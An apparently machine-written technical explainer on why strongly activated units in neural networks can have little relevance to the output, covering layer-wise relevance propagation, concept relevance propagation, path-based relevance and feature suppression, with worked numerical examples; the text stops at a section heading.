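# Why strongly activated units in a neural network can have little relevance to its output

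## Activation, relevance and the rule that links them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small computing elements, called units or neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it and produces one number, its activation, which measures how strongly the unit responds to the input. In networks that classify images, some units respond to things a person can name, such as fur or the buttons on a keyboard. A unit can respond strongly to an image and still contribute little or nothing to the network's output.

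Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a case in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. Its filter 446 responds to buttons and small tiles, including the buttons in a photograph of a television remote control. But when they calculated how much each filter contributed to the score for "remote control", filter 446 received no credit. Filters 7 and 94, which respond to round buttons, received mostly positive credit, and filter 357, which responds to typical keyboard layouts, received negative credit, although all four had responded to similar parts of the picture. Filter 446 is highly relevant to the class "typewriter keyboard". Achtibat and colleagues guess that it represents a mixture of round and angular buttons that doesn't suit remote controls or laptops very well.

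Achtibat and colleagues' general explanation is that a unit's relevance depends not only on its activation but also on the relevance of the later units it feeds and on how features combine there. Explaining this more fully requires an exact account of activation and relevance.

### What a unit computes

Take a unit *j* that gets its inputs from the units *i* of the previous layer. Each connection has a weight $w_{ij}$, a number that training has fixed and that stays the same for every input. The unit does three things:

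$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j)$$

A unit $j$ multiplies each incoming activation $a_i$ by the connection's weight to get the contribution $z_{ij}$. The connection is excitatory if the weight is positive and inhibitory if it is negative. The unit then adds up the contributions and its bias $b_j$, a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. In most image networks this function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero.

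Running an input through all the layers in this way, from first to last, is called the forward pass. In a classifier, the last layer has one unit per class, and the value of the "dog" unit is the network's score for "dog".

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a filter (a small set of weights) slides across the picture and computes the same feature at every position. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel. Because every cell comes from the same weights, researchers commonly treat the whole channel as a single unit and use the sum or maximum over its positions as its activation. The filters in the remote-control example are units in this sense.

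In a forward pass, a unit's activation depends only on the input and the layers before the unit. Deleting all the later layers, or replacing them with those of a different classifier, would not change the activation. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) make this point in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* when they distinguish their method from plotting activations. An activation alone therefore doesn't show how the rest of the network used it.

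### Relevance to one output

Relevance is the signed share of one chosen output that a backward calculation assigns to a unit for a given input. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it, as Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) state for the pixels of an image in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*.

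Relevance is defined for one chosen output, and its sign can change with that choice. In the remote-control example, filter 357 counted against "remote control", but on pictures of laptops, with "laptop" as the chosen output, it counted clearly in favour. For text classifiers too, *What is relevant in a text document?* describes a separate calculation for each possible class. Achtibat and colleagues show with handwritten digits that sending all the outputs back at once mixes their results together, so the sign no longer has a specific meaning and the result shows only that a feature mattered to some output.

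A filter's relevance also depends on the input. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows this with photographs of ships. The wheelhouse is the part that counts towards "ship" in some photographs, and the sails or the bow in others. Any statement about the relevance of filter 446 therefore has to specify both the input and the output.

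Relevance also differs from sensitivity, though the two are often confused. The sensitivity of an output to some quantity is its gradient, or how fast the output changes when that quantity changes slightly. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, explain the difference with a linear classifier, whose output is a sum of input values times weights, $f(x) = \sum_p x_p w_p$. The relevance of input *p* is the term it adds to the sum, $x_p w_p$. Sensitivity analysis gives $w_p^2$, or the absolute value of $w_p$ in some versions, neither of which depends on the input value. If a feature has a weight of 3 but is absent from the image, so that its value is 0, its sensitivity is $3^2 = 9$ and its relevance is 0.

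Their picture example is a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis shows what would change the "scooter" score, so it marks parts of the empty street where adding something like a motorbike would raise it. The relevance map shows what made the score as high as it is instead of zero, so it marks the scooter. Bach and colleagues add that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there, so a gradient at the input is unsuitable for dividing up the value.

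Some experimental evidence supports preferring relevance when the aim is to explain a given score. Samek and colleagues report that disturbing the image regions ranked highest by relevance lowers the classification score faster than disturbing those ranked highest by sensitivity. However, this result comes from the developers of the relevance method, and because it concerns regions of the input image, it doesn't establish whether hidden units behave the same way.

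### The basic rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules for computing relevance. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to explain image classifiers pixel by pixel, covering neural networks and an older type of classifier that works on collections of local image features. They defined it as a set of constraints on acceptable rules, then proposed particular rules. The relevance of hidden units was only an intermediate result in computing the relevance of pixels, and it received little attention in most later work, according to Achtibat and colleagues.

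The calculation starts at the output. One picks the class to explain, sets the relevance of its output unit equal to its score, and sets the relevance of all other output units to zero. Many classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to recordings of how people walk, removes the softmax and starts from the score that would have gone into it.

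From there the calculation goes back one layer at a time. Under the basic rule, a unit *j* with relevance $R_j$ sends each of its inputs *i* a message, and an input's relevance is the sum of the messages that reach it:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Unit *j* divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to $z_j$ in the forward pass. A unit that feeds several later units gets a message from each. In a seven-neuron toy network from Bach and colleagues, for example, neuron 3 feeds neurons 5 and 6, so its relevance is the message from neuron 5 plus the message from neuron 6.

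A unit can be more active than another and still receive less relevance. Let the output unit have two inputs and no bias. The first input has activation 4 and weight 0.5, and the second has activation 1 and weight 3. Their contributions are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3, so the output's score is $z = 5$. The output's relevance equals its score, and the rule splits it into 2 for the first input and 3 for the second, even though the first is four times as active.

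The rule uses the product of activation and weight, and here the weight is small where the activation is large. The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, its activation becomes ten times larger on every input, but the network computes the same function. In the example, the first unit would then have activation 40 and weight 0.05, and its contribution and relevance would both still be 2.

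Inhibitory inputs get negative shares. If a third input with activation 2 and weight −1 is added to the same output unit, it contributes −2, $z$ falls to 3, and the relevances become 2, 3 and −2. Bach and colleagues note that, more generally, a message has the opposite sign to $R_j$ whenever the input's contribution has the opposite sign to $z$.

The ReLU has one input and one output, so on the backward pass the relevance that arrives at its output goes unchanged to its input. It still affects relevance indirectly, because it determines the value that the unit passes forward and hence how much relevance the unit can get from later layers.

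### Conservation, and where it leaks

In both versions of the example, the shares add up to the output (2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 3 − 2 = 3). If there are no biases, the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ for a given *j* sum to one, so each unit passes on all the relevance it receives, and the total relevance in every layer equals the output score. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares this principle to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

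Conservation fixes the total relevance in a layer but not the total activation. The units' relevances must add up to the score, so if the score is 5, the layer's net relevance is 5, even if hundreds of its units are strongly active.

Bach and colleagues show that when unit *j* has a bias, its messages add up to $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, so the equality no longer holds. If the two-input example has a bias of 1, both $z$ and the relevance of the output are 6. The inputs still get 2 and 3, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. With a bias of −1, the output is 4 but the inputs still get 2 and 3, so the layer below has more relevance than the output. One can redistribute the difference among the inputs or just keep track of it.

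The basic rule can also produce very large messages when $z_j$ is close to zero. Suppose two contributions of 3 and −2.9 nearly cancel, so that $z_j = 0.1$, and the later layers have given *j* a relevance of 1. The messages are 30 and −29, which add up to 1 as they should, but each is far larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the messages bounded but loses a little relevance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still attaches the same warning to this formula, which it calls the "z-rule".

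Conservation alone does not determine relevance, as a counterexample from Bach and colleagues shows. If the contributions are again 2, 3 and −2, their total is 3. Dividing that total in proportion to their absolute sizes gives shares of about 0.86, 1.29 and 0.86. These shares add up to 3, but the third unit gets positive credit even though it lowered the output. A relevance score therefore depends on the rule used, and other rules in the LRP family can divide the same output differently.

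Relevance scores can still identify features that affect a classifier's decision. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed them for the pixels of horse photographs, using an image classifier that was not a neural network. They found the relevance concentrated on a source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the decision for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari switched the prediction from "car" to "horse".

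### Three views of what a unit does

The activation view describes a unit by the inputs that activate it most (activation maximization). The relevance view describes it by the inputs for which it is most relevant to a given output (relevance maximization), so the same unit can have different descriptions for different outputs. The ablation view describes it by how the output changes when the unit is set to zero or to some typical value.

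In the two-input example, setting the second unit to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2. This drop of 3 equals the unit's relevance, so ablation and relevance agree exactly. They are not guaranteed to agree when several layers and ReLUs lie between the unit and the output.

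## How relevance passed down from later layers sets a unit's relevance

Under the basic rule, a unit *i* gets the fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ of the relevance of each later unit *j* that it feeds. Because $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, the activation $a_i$ is a factor in every one of these messages, so we can take it out of the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = a_i c_i, \qquad c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{R_j}{z_j}$$

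The factor $c_i$ is the unit's multiplier. It is computed from the unit's outgoing weights and the relevance $R_j$ and total input $z_j$ of each later unit. The unit's own activation affects $c_i$ only through its contribution to each $z_j$.

A unit with activation 10 and multiplier 0.1 therefore has the same relevance as a unit with activation 1 and multiplier 1. If the multiplier is zero, the relevance is zero whatever the activation. If the multiplier is negative, a higher activation makes the unit stronger evidence against the output.

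Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, derive this product for the positive-only rule, which divides relevance only among excitatory inputs. They argue that the multiplier is approximately constant because the unit's activation affects it only through two nested sums. They need this to treat the unit's relevance as its activation times a constant, divide that relevance among the unit's inputs, and repeat the process one layer down.

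### Repeating the step up to the output

The relevance of a later unit is also its activation times its multiplier. Putting $R_j = a_j c_j$ into the formula gives

$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,c_j$$

For an active ReLU unit, $a_j = z_j$ and the ratio is 1. A unit that the ReLU has switched off has no activation and passes nothing back. So under the basic rule, a unit's multiplier is the weighted sum of the multipliers of the active units it feeds. (In a ReLU network this is also how one calculates the gradient of the output with respect to the unit.)

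A unit is relevant if it contributes to units that are themselves relevant. This definition is not circular because the chain ends at the output layer, where the chosen output has a multiplier of 1 and all the others have 0. Choosing a different output changes those starting values, and the change passes down through every layer.

### One network, two outputs

Take a small network without biases. Two hidden units have activations $h_1 = 10$ and $h_2 = 2$. They feed two later units:

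$$k_1 = h_1 = 10, \qquad k_2 = 0.2h_1 + 3h_2 = 2 + 6 = 8$$

These in turn feed two outputs:

$$A = 0.1k_1 + 2k_2 = 1 + 16 = 17, \qquad B = k_1 - 0.5k_2 = 10 - 4 = 6$$

The explanation of A starts with the later units, $k_1$ and $k_2$, whose multipliers are their weights to A, 0.1 and 2. Multiplying these by the units' activations gives $k_1$ a relevance of 1 and $k_2$ a relevance of 16. One layer down, $h_1$ has the multiplier $1 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.5$ and $h_2$ has $3 \times 2 = 6$. Multiplying by their activations gives $h_1$ a relevance of 5 and $h_2$ a relevance of 12.

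For B, the later units have multipliers 1 and −0.5, so the multiplier of $h_1$ is $1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) = 0.9$ and the multiplier of $h_2$ is $3 \times (-0.5) = -1.5$.

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 2 | |
| Multiplier for A | 0.5 | 6 | |
| Relevance for A | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Multiplier for B | 0.9 | −1.5 | |
| Relevance for B | 9 | −3 | 6 |

Both calculations use the same activations, because there was only one forward pass. Yet $h_2$ has the highest relevance for A and negative relevance for B, while $h_1$, which is five times as active, has the second-highest relevance for A and the highest for B.

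The fractions by which $k_1$ and $k_2$ divide their relevance are also the same for A and B. All of the input to $k_1$ comes from $h_1$, so $h_1$ gets all of $k_1$'s relevance. Of the 8 that reach $k_2$, 2 come from $h_1$ and 6 from $h_2$, so $h_1$ gets a quarter of $k_2$'s relevance. For A, it gets all of 1 and a quarter of 16, which makes 5. For B, it gets all of 10 and a quarter of −4, which makes 9. The two results therefore differ only because the relevance of $k_1$ and $k_2$ differs between A and B. For A, $h_1$ gets little relevance because most of its activity goes into $k_1$, which contributes little to A.

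A strongly active unit can also receive zero relevance. For a third output, $C = 5k_2 - k_1 = 40 - 10 = 30$, $k_2$ has relevance 40 and $k_1$ has −10. The unit $h_1$ gets a quarter of the 40, which is 10, and all of the −10, so its relevance is zero, and $h_2$ gets the full 30. A unit that feeds highly relevant units can therefore still be irrelevant, because the relevance it gets from them can cancel.

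### Adding up paths

The same numbers come out if we follow each path from a hidden unit to the output separately. A path's relevance is the starting activation times the weights along the way:

$$h_1 \to k_1 \to A: \; 10 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 1, \qquad h_1 \to k_2 \to A: \; 10 \times 0.2 \times 2 = 4$$

The relevance of $h_1$ for A is the sum of the relevances of its two paths, 5. The only path from $h_2$ runs through $k_2$ and has relevance $2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$. For B, the two paths from $h_1$ have relevances 10 and −1, and the path from $h_2$ has relevance −3. In general, a unit's relevance is the sum of the relevances of all the paths through it.

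The idea of giving relevance to whole paths comes from work on graph neural networks. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and neighbouring nodes exchange information at every layer. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) point out that a score for each node doesn't show whether the node matters by itself or because of what it is connected to. They instead score "walks", which are sequences with one node from each layer. Their calculation uses the same factorisation as above, except that each walk has its own multiplier. At every layer, a mask keeps only the relevance at the chosen node, and removing the mask from one layer sums over all the nodes there.

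They tested the scores on several networks, including VGG-16, which they treated as a graph network over a 14 × 14 grid of image positions. In one test they added positions in the order given by the explanation and averaged the output over the whole sequence, so a higher number means a better explanation. The result was 14.04 for walk scores, 13.18 for ordinary LRP scores of single positions, and 7.90 for a random order, so the single-position scores already provided most of the improvement over chance. In the same test on a sentiment classifier, a competing method, GNNExplainer, scored slightly higher than the walk scores (20.23 against 20.05).

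*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) explains a network's prediction that a molecule causes mutations. The walks pick out a nitro group (one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms) together with the carbon ring next to it, a combination that laboratory studies also link to mutations. Scores for single nodes, here atoms, can't express such a joint contribution.

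Paths are difficult to work with because their number grows exponentially with depth. Even a small classifier of handwritten digits with 784 pixels and hidden layers of 256 and 128 units has about 25.7 million paths from the pixels to each output. Xiong and colleagues solve this by noticing that a path's relevance is a product of one factor per layer, like the probability of a sequence of states in a Markov chain (a random process in which each step depends only on the one before). Unlike probabilities, some of the factors may be negative, but the algebra is the same. One can therefore add up paths layer by layer in a single backward pass instead of listing them, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with depth.

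The multipliers in the worked network do this. For $h_1$ and A, the sum over paths is $10 \times 1 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 0.2 \times 2$. Factoring out 10 gives $10 \times (0.1 + 0.4)$, and the bracket is the multiplier. Finding the most relevant individual paths takes a different algorithm. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives one that runs in polynomial time and is exact for paths between neurons but approximate for walks between nodes.

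### The Normalized Relevance Measure

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) defines all other relevance in terms of the relevance of paths. It requires that an empty set of paths have relevance 0, that all the paths together have relevance 1, and that when sets with no path in common are combined, the relevance of the combined set be the sum of theirs. Probabilities obey the same three rules, but relevance may be negative.

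In the worked network, normalising means dividing by the output score. For A, the three paths have relevances 1/17, 4/17 and 12/17, and we can define three kinds of quantity:

- The *marginal* relevance of $h_1$ is the sum over all paths through it, 5/17 or about 0.29.
- The *joint* relevance of $h_1$ and $k_2$ is the sum over the paths that pass through both, 4/17 or about 0.24.
- The *conditional* relevance of $h_1$ given $k_2$ is their joint relevance divided by the marginal relevance of $k_2$, which is (4/17)/(16/17) = 1/4.

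That last number is the fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ from the basic rule. It is also 1/4 for B, because (−1/6)/(−4/6) = 1/4. This again shows that the output changes how much relevance the later units have to pass down, but not how they divide it locally.

Unlike probabilities, marginal relevances can be negative or greater than 1. For B, the marginal relevance of $h_1$ is 9/6 = 1.5 and that of $h_2$ is −0.5. When some paths are negative, joint relevance can also increase as one includes units from more layers, although Xiong and colleagues write that it decreases, as joint probability does. For B, $h_1$ and $k_1$ together have a relevance of 10/6, more than the 9/6 of $h_1$ alone. The framework requires each unit's incoming contributions to have a positive sum, because otherwise the normalisation fails. For a ReLU unit without a bias, this means that the unit is active.

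In practice, normalisation is useful largely for comparing relevances from different layers. Xiong and colleagues demonstrate this with a recurrent network, which applies the same layer at each time step, so that inputs from different times enter at different depths. They trained it on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the label. Normalised relevance was much higher at step 80 than anywhere else. Unnormalised relevance, calculated with a rule that multiplies the excitatory shares by 1.5, grew very rapidly towards the early steps. The choice of rule makes the contrast look more dramatic, since a rule that conserves relevance wouldn't have inflated the totals in this way.

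They also tested joint relevance against interventions on the network. To measure how much two units in different layers contribute together, they remove each unit separately and then both at once, and combine the resulting outputs. For $h_1$ and $k_2$ with output A, the original output is 17, the output without $h_1$ is 12, without $k_2$ it is 1, and without either it is 0:

$$17 - 12 - 1 + 0 = 4$$

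This is exactly the relevance of the path through both units. In a real network, removing a unit can switch ReLUs on or off, so the two are only approximately equal. For pairs of hidden units in the digit classifier mentioned above, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured joint contribution. The correlation was 0.46 for the sum of the two units' separate relevances, 0.20 for the drop in output when both were removed, and 0.15 for the sum of their activations. For pairs of VGG-16 channels, across 100 ImageNet photographs, the correlation was 0.53 for joint relevance and at most 0.05 for the alternatives.

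The differences are large, but the alternatives weren't designed to measure interactions. In the worked network, adding the separate relevances of $h_1$ and $k_2$ for A gives 5 + 16 = 21, a sum not meant to estimate the 4 that flows through both. So the experiment is good evidence that path sums capture how units in different layers work together, at least in these two networks. It provides little evidence on whether activation or relevance better describes a single unit.

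### Isolating the relevance through one unit

In the path framework, ordinary LRP sums over all paths from a given input to the chosen output. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced, keeps only those paths that also pass through a chosen hidden unit. It does this with a mask on the backward pass:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j R_j, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if unit } j \text{ is chosen} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

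The calculation runs as usual from the output down to the chosen unit's layer. There the mask sets the relevance of all the other units to zero, and only the chosen unit's relevance is passed down to the input. Montavon and colleagues had already suggested filtering relevance like this in their 2017 tutorial, to separate components that a single heat map mixes together.

For output A, choosing $k_2$ means deleting the relevance of 1 at $k_1$ and keeping the 16 at $k_2$. Then $h_1$ gets 4 and $h_2$ gets 12. Choosing $k_1$ instead gives $h_1$ 1 and $h_2$ nothing. The two masked results add up to the unmasked relevances, 5 for $h_1$ and 12 for $h_2$. Because the rule conserves relevance, the masked relevances in any lower layer sum to the chosen unit's total contribution (4 + 12 = 16 for $k_2$).

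In a convolutional network, the mask normally selects a whole channel at all its positions. When several layers have masks, only the paths that pass through a selected unit in each of those layers are kept. Layers without a mask don't restrict the paths. Masking changes only the backward calculation and leaves every activation unchanged, so it differs from removing the other units from the network.

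Achtibat and colleagues apply this to a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary heat map highlights mainly the head, but doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of its markings mattered. Masking one channel at a time separates a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel on the head from two "dots" channels on the body, and shows that the dotted texture contributes most. The researchers chose these names based on example pictures.

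They also follow relevance from one channel into the channels below it. In a VGG-16, they start with a channel they call "animal on branch" and a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. Most of the relevance goes to lower channels for wood and for colourful plumage. So a lower channel can be relevant to "bee-eater" because "animal on branch" is relevant and depends on it, as we would expect from the recursive formula.

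### The button filters

The four button filters from the remote-control example show how much the multiplier can matter in a trained network. Achtibat and colleagues found these filters from activations alone, by comparing how similar the activation maps of channels in a late convolutional layer were on a set of example images. Filters 7, 94 and 357 clustered around filter 446. The cluster's example images include typewriter keys, telephone keys, round dials and roofing shingles.

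Someone who saw only this might merge the four filters into one "button" concept. The researchers therefore asked whether the filters encode a concept together, duplicate one another, or help tell classes apart. They calculated the relevance for the correct class in photographs of remote controls and laptops, using CRP's mask to separate the filters.

| Filter | What it represents | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop computer" |
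|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons | Mostly positive | Negative |
| 94 | Round buttons | Mostly positive | Negative |
| 357 | Typical keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | A mixture of round and angular buttons | None | None or weakly negative |

The network apparently uses the small differences between these similar filters to decide what kind of object the buttons belong to.

This case is less controlled than the worked example because the photograph changes along with the output, so the activations change too. But an activation after a ReLU can't be negative. A channel's relevance is the sum of activation times multiplier over all its positions, and the multiplier can differ between positions. A filter whose relevance goes from positive to negative must therefore have had negative multipliers for the second class, at least at some positions in the picture. So the sign changes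 for filters 7, 94 and 357 come from later layers, however the activations changed.

The evidence is mostly visual. Achtibat and colleagues show an example picture for each class and describe the heat maps in words, but they don't count how often the pattern holds across many photographs. They also don't establish why filter 446 receives no relevance for "remote control". Its connections to the later units that matter for that class could be weak, or its positive and negative paths could cancel, as they did for $h_1$ and output C. They suggest that the filter's mixture of round and angular buttons suits neither class, which is compatible with both explanations.

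## How interactions between features change relevance

In the example network from the previous section, every later unit stays active as long as $h_1$ and $h_2$ are positive. The multiplier of $h_1$ for output A is therefore 0.5 on every such input, so the relevance of $h_1$ is half its activation. In trained networks, however, a ReLU can switch off, and whether it does depends on several features at once. A unit's multiplier, and so its relevance, then depends on which other features are present.

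*Explaining Explanations* (2020), which proposes a way to measure interactions between features, gives two readings of the term: the combined effect of two features on the output, or the importance of one feature explained in terms of another. The second reading fits the question here, which is how a unit's relevance changes when its own activation stays the same and only a neighbour's changes. (A neighbour is another unit in the same layer that feeds the same later unit.)

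### Switching off a later unit

Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the point with a single later unit *y* that has one excitatory and one inhibitory input:

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b), \qquad w_1 > 0, \; w_2 < 0$$

Under the basic rule, the relevance of each input is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{w_i x_i}{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b}\, R_y & \text{if } y > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } y = 0 \end{cases}$$

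The paper illustrates two clusters of inputs to this unit. In one, both features are strongly active, but the inhibitory contribution outweighs the excitatory one and *y* is zero. In the other, the activations are lower and *y* is positive. A search for the inputs that most activate $x_1$ and $x_2$ would return the first cluster, in which neither feature contributes anything through *y*.

For example, suppose the weights are 1 and −1, the bias is 0, and the relevance of *y* equals its activation, as it would if *y* were the output. If $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, then $y = 2$, and the basic rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of $\frac{3}{2} \times 2 = 3$ and $x_2$ a relevance of $\frac{-1}{2} \times 2 = -1$. If $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 9$, the weighted sum is $8 - 9 = -1$, the ReLU outputs 0, and both relevances are 0. In the second case, $x_1$ is more than twice as active as in the first but has no relevance.

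| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | Basic rule: $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Positive-only rule: $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 and −1 | 2 and 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 and −2 | 6 and 0 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 8 and −7 | 1 and 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The two rules agree in the last row because an inactive unit contributes nothing to the next layer, so it receives no relevance from that layer and has none for either rule to divide.

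A unit with zero relevance can still have influenced the result. Here, $x_2$ has a large effect because it lowers *y* from 8 to 0, and removing it would bring *y* back to 8. Its relevance is zero because relevance divides up the value that a later unit actually has, and the value of *y* is 0.

A unit can also lose its relevance when a ReLU further downstream switches off. Suppose that *y* feeds a unit $t = \max(0,\, 2y - u)$, where *u* is the activation of another unit. With $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, *y* is active at 2, but if *u* is 5, then *t* is 0. If *t* is the only unit that *y* feeds, then *y*, $x_1$ and $x_2$ all have zero relevance. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) give the general condition that a hidden unit has zero relevance if no active connection leads onward from it.

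In the construction above, $x_1$ feeds only one later unit. Most units in a trained network feed many, so a single closed ReLU may remove much of a strongly active unit's relevance but usually not all of it. Suppose $x_1$ also feeds a second later unit $v = 0.25x_1$, and the score is $y + v$. With $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 2$, the basic rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 8 through $y$ and 2 through $v$, or 10 in total. When $x_2$ rises to 9, the ReLU closes and only the 2 through $v$ remains.

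### Suppression in trained image networks

The construction needs units that one feature excites and another suppresses. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, found such units in networks of increasing realism. They first built a network by hand, modelled on a circuit that flies use to detect motion. Its first layer has one channel for left-to-right movement and another for right-to-left movement, and one of its outputs combines them with weights of 1 and −1. When objects move in both directions, both channels respond and the output stays low, as *y* does when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both high.

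In one experiment, a two-layer network was trained to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. For the "no green pixel" output, training produced a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that responds to green.

Researchers tested networks trained on ImageNet photographs by finding the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier, then pasting a small patch into a random corner of each image. In VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with the patch that activates the channel least. In ResNet-50, another common image classifier, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Random patches lowered activation only slightly, so merely disturbing the picture doesn't explain the larger drop.

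Hesse and colleagues selected the patches for their suppressive effect, so the experiment shows that strong suppression is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary photographs. It also measures the activation of the suppressed channel, not the relevance of the features that feed it. The examples suggest that suppression matters most in channels that help to separate closely related classes. One ResNet-50 channel responds to features of Border collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues found the same pattern in other channels of this kind.

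Hesse and colleagues also point out that methods of this kind can give credit only to features that are present. With $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 0$, *y* is 8 and $x_2$ has relevance 0, even though *y* is this high only because $x_2$ is absent. Their remedy is to explain the same class on images of other classes, where the suppressing feature does appear and should get a negative score. The table above implies a limit to this remedy when one uses LRP. The negative score appears when $x_2$ is 2 or 7, but once $x_2$ has switched *y* off completely, its score is zero again. (When Hesse and colleagues search for inputs that suppress a unit, they avoid the same problem by minimising its value before the ReLU.)

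### Sharing the relevance of an active unit

When *y* stays active, it passes relevance to its inputs, and the rule determines how much each one receives. In the second and third rows of the table, $x_1$ stays at 8 while $x_2$ rises from 2 to 7. The basic rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 8 in both rows, while the positive-only rule gives it 6 in the second row and 1 in the third.

The basic rule gives the same answer because two changes offset each other. As $x_2$ rises, the relevance of *y* falls from 6 to 1, but the fraction that goes to $x_1$ rises from 8/6 to 8/1. The remainder, −2 and then −7, goes to the inhibitory input $x_2$. Under the positive-only rule, $x_1$ gets all of *y*'s relevance because it is the only excitatory input. Suppression by $x_2$ therefore lowers the relevance of $x_1$, while $x_2$ gets zero.

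Another input can also raise a unit's relevance under the positive-only rule. If $x_1$ stays at 8 and $x_2$ at 7, adding a third input $x_3$ with weight 1 and activation 8 raises *y* from 1 to 9. The positive-only rule splits the 9 equally between $x_1$ and $x_3$, so the relevance of $x_1$ rises from 1 to 4.5. Under the basic rule, it stays at 8.

A third rule, the alpha-beta rule, divides relevance separately among the excitatory and the inhibitory inputs. In the version Samek and colleagues describe, the excitatory inputs together get α times the relevance of *y* and the inhibitory inputs get −β times it, with α − β = 1 so that the total is conserved. The positive-only rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. Another common choice is α = 2, β = 1, which Samek and colleagues say produces sharp heat maps. With these values, when $x_2$ is 2, the relevance of $x_1$ is 12 and that of $x_2$ is −6. When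 $x_2$ is 7, they are 2 and −1. So as the inhibitory input becomes more active and suppresses *y* more, its relevance becomes less negative.

Even when $x_2$ is only 0.01, and so almost inactive, it gets −7.99, because *y* is 7.99 and $x_2$ is the only inhibitory input. If $x_2$ is exactly 0, there is no inhibitory input to take the negative share. Gibaru and Nyiri note that implementations usually drop that share, which breaks conservation. In this example, $x_1$ would get 16 from a unit whose relevance is 8. A number like −7.99 also partly reflects the choice of the two weights, which depends on the user's focus, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), a guide to software for such calculations.

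The basic rule's insensitivity to $x_2$ extends beyond this small example. Under that rule, a unit's multiplier depends only on the weights and on which later units are active, so neighbours in a ReLU network can change the unit's relevance only by switching later units on or off. Max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, is another such switch. The same property is a problem for *Explaining Explanations*, which measures interactions with second derivatives, because a ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it is defined. The paper therefore replaces the ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape, before calculating the explanation.

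Relevance under the basic rule can therefore jump after a small change in the input. With $x_1$ at 8, raising $x_2$ from 7.99 to 8.01 changes *y* by only 0.01, but the relevance of $x_1$ drops from 8 to 0 under the basic rule and from 0.01 to 0 under the positive-only rule. Gibaru and Nyiri prove this contrast for ReLU networks in general and also measure it on VGG-16. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to the input changed the basic rule's relevance map by 1.5% and the other rules' maps by between 0.06% and 0.11%.

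### Opposed paths

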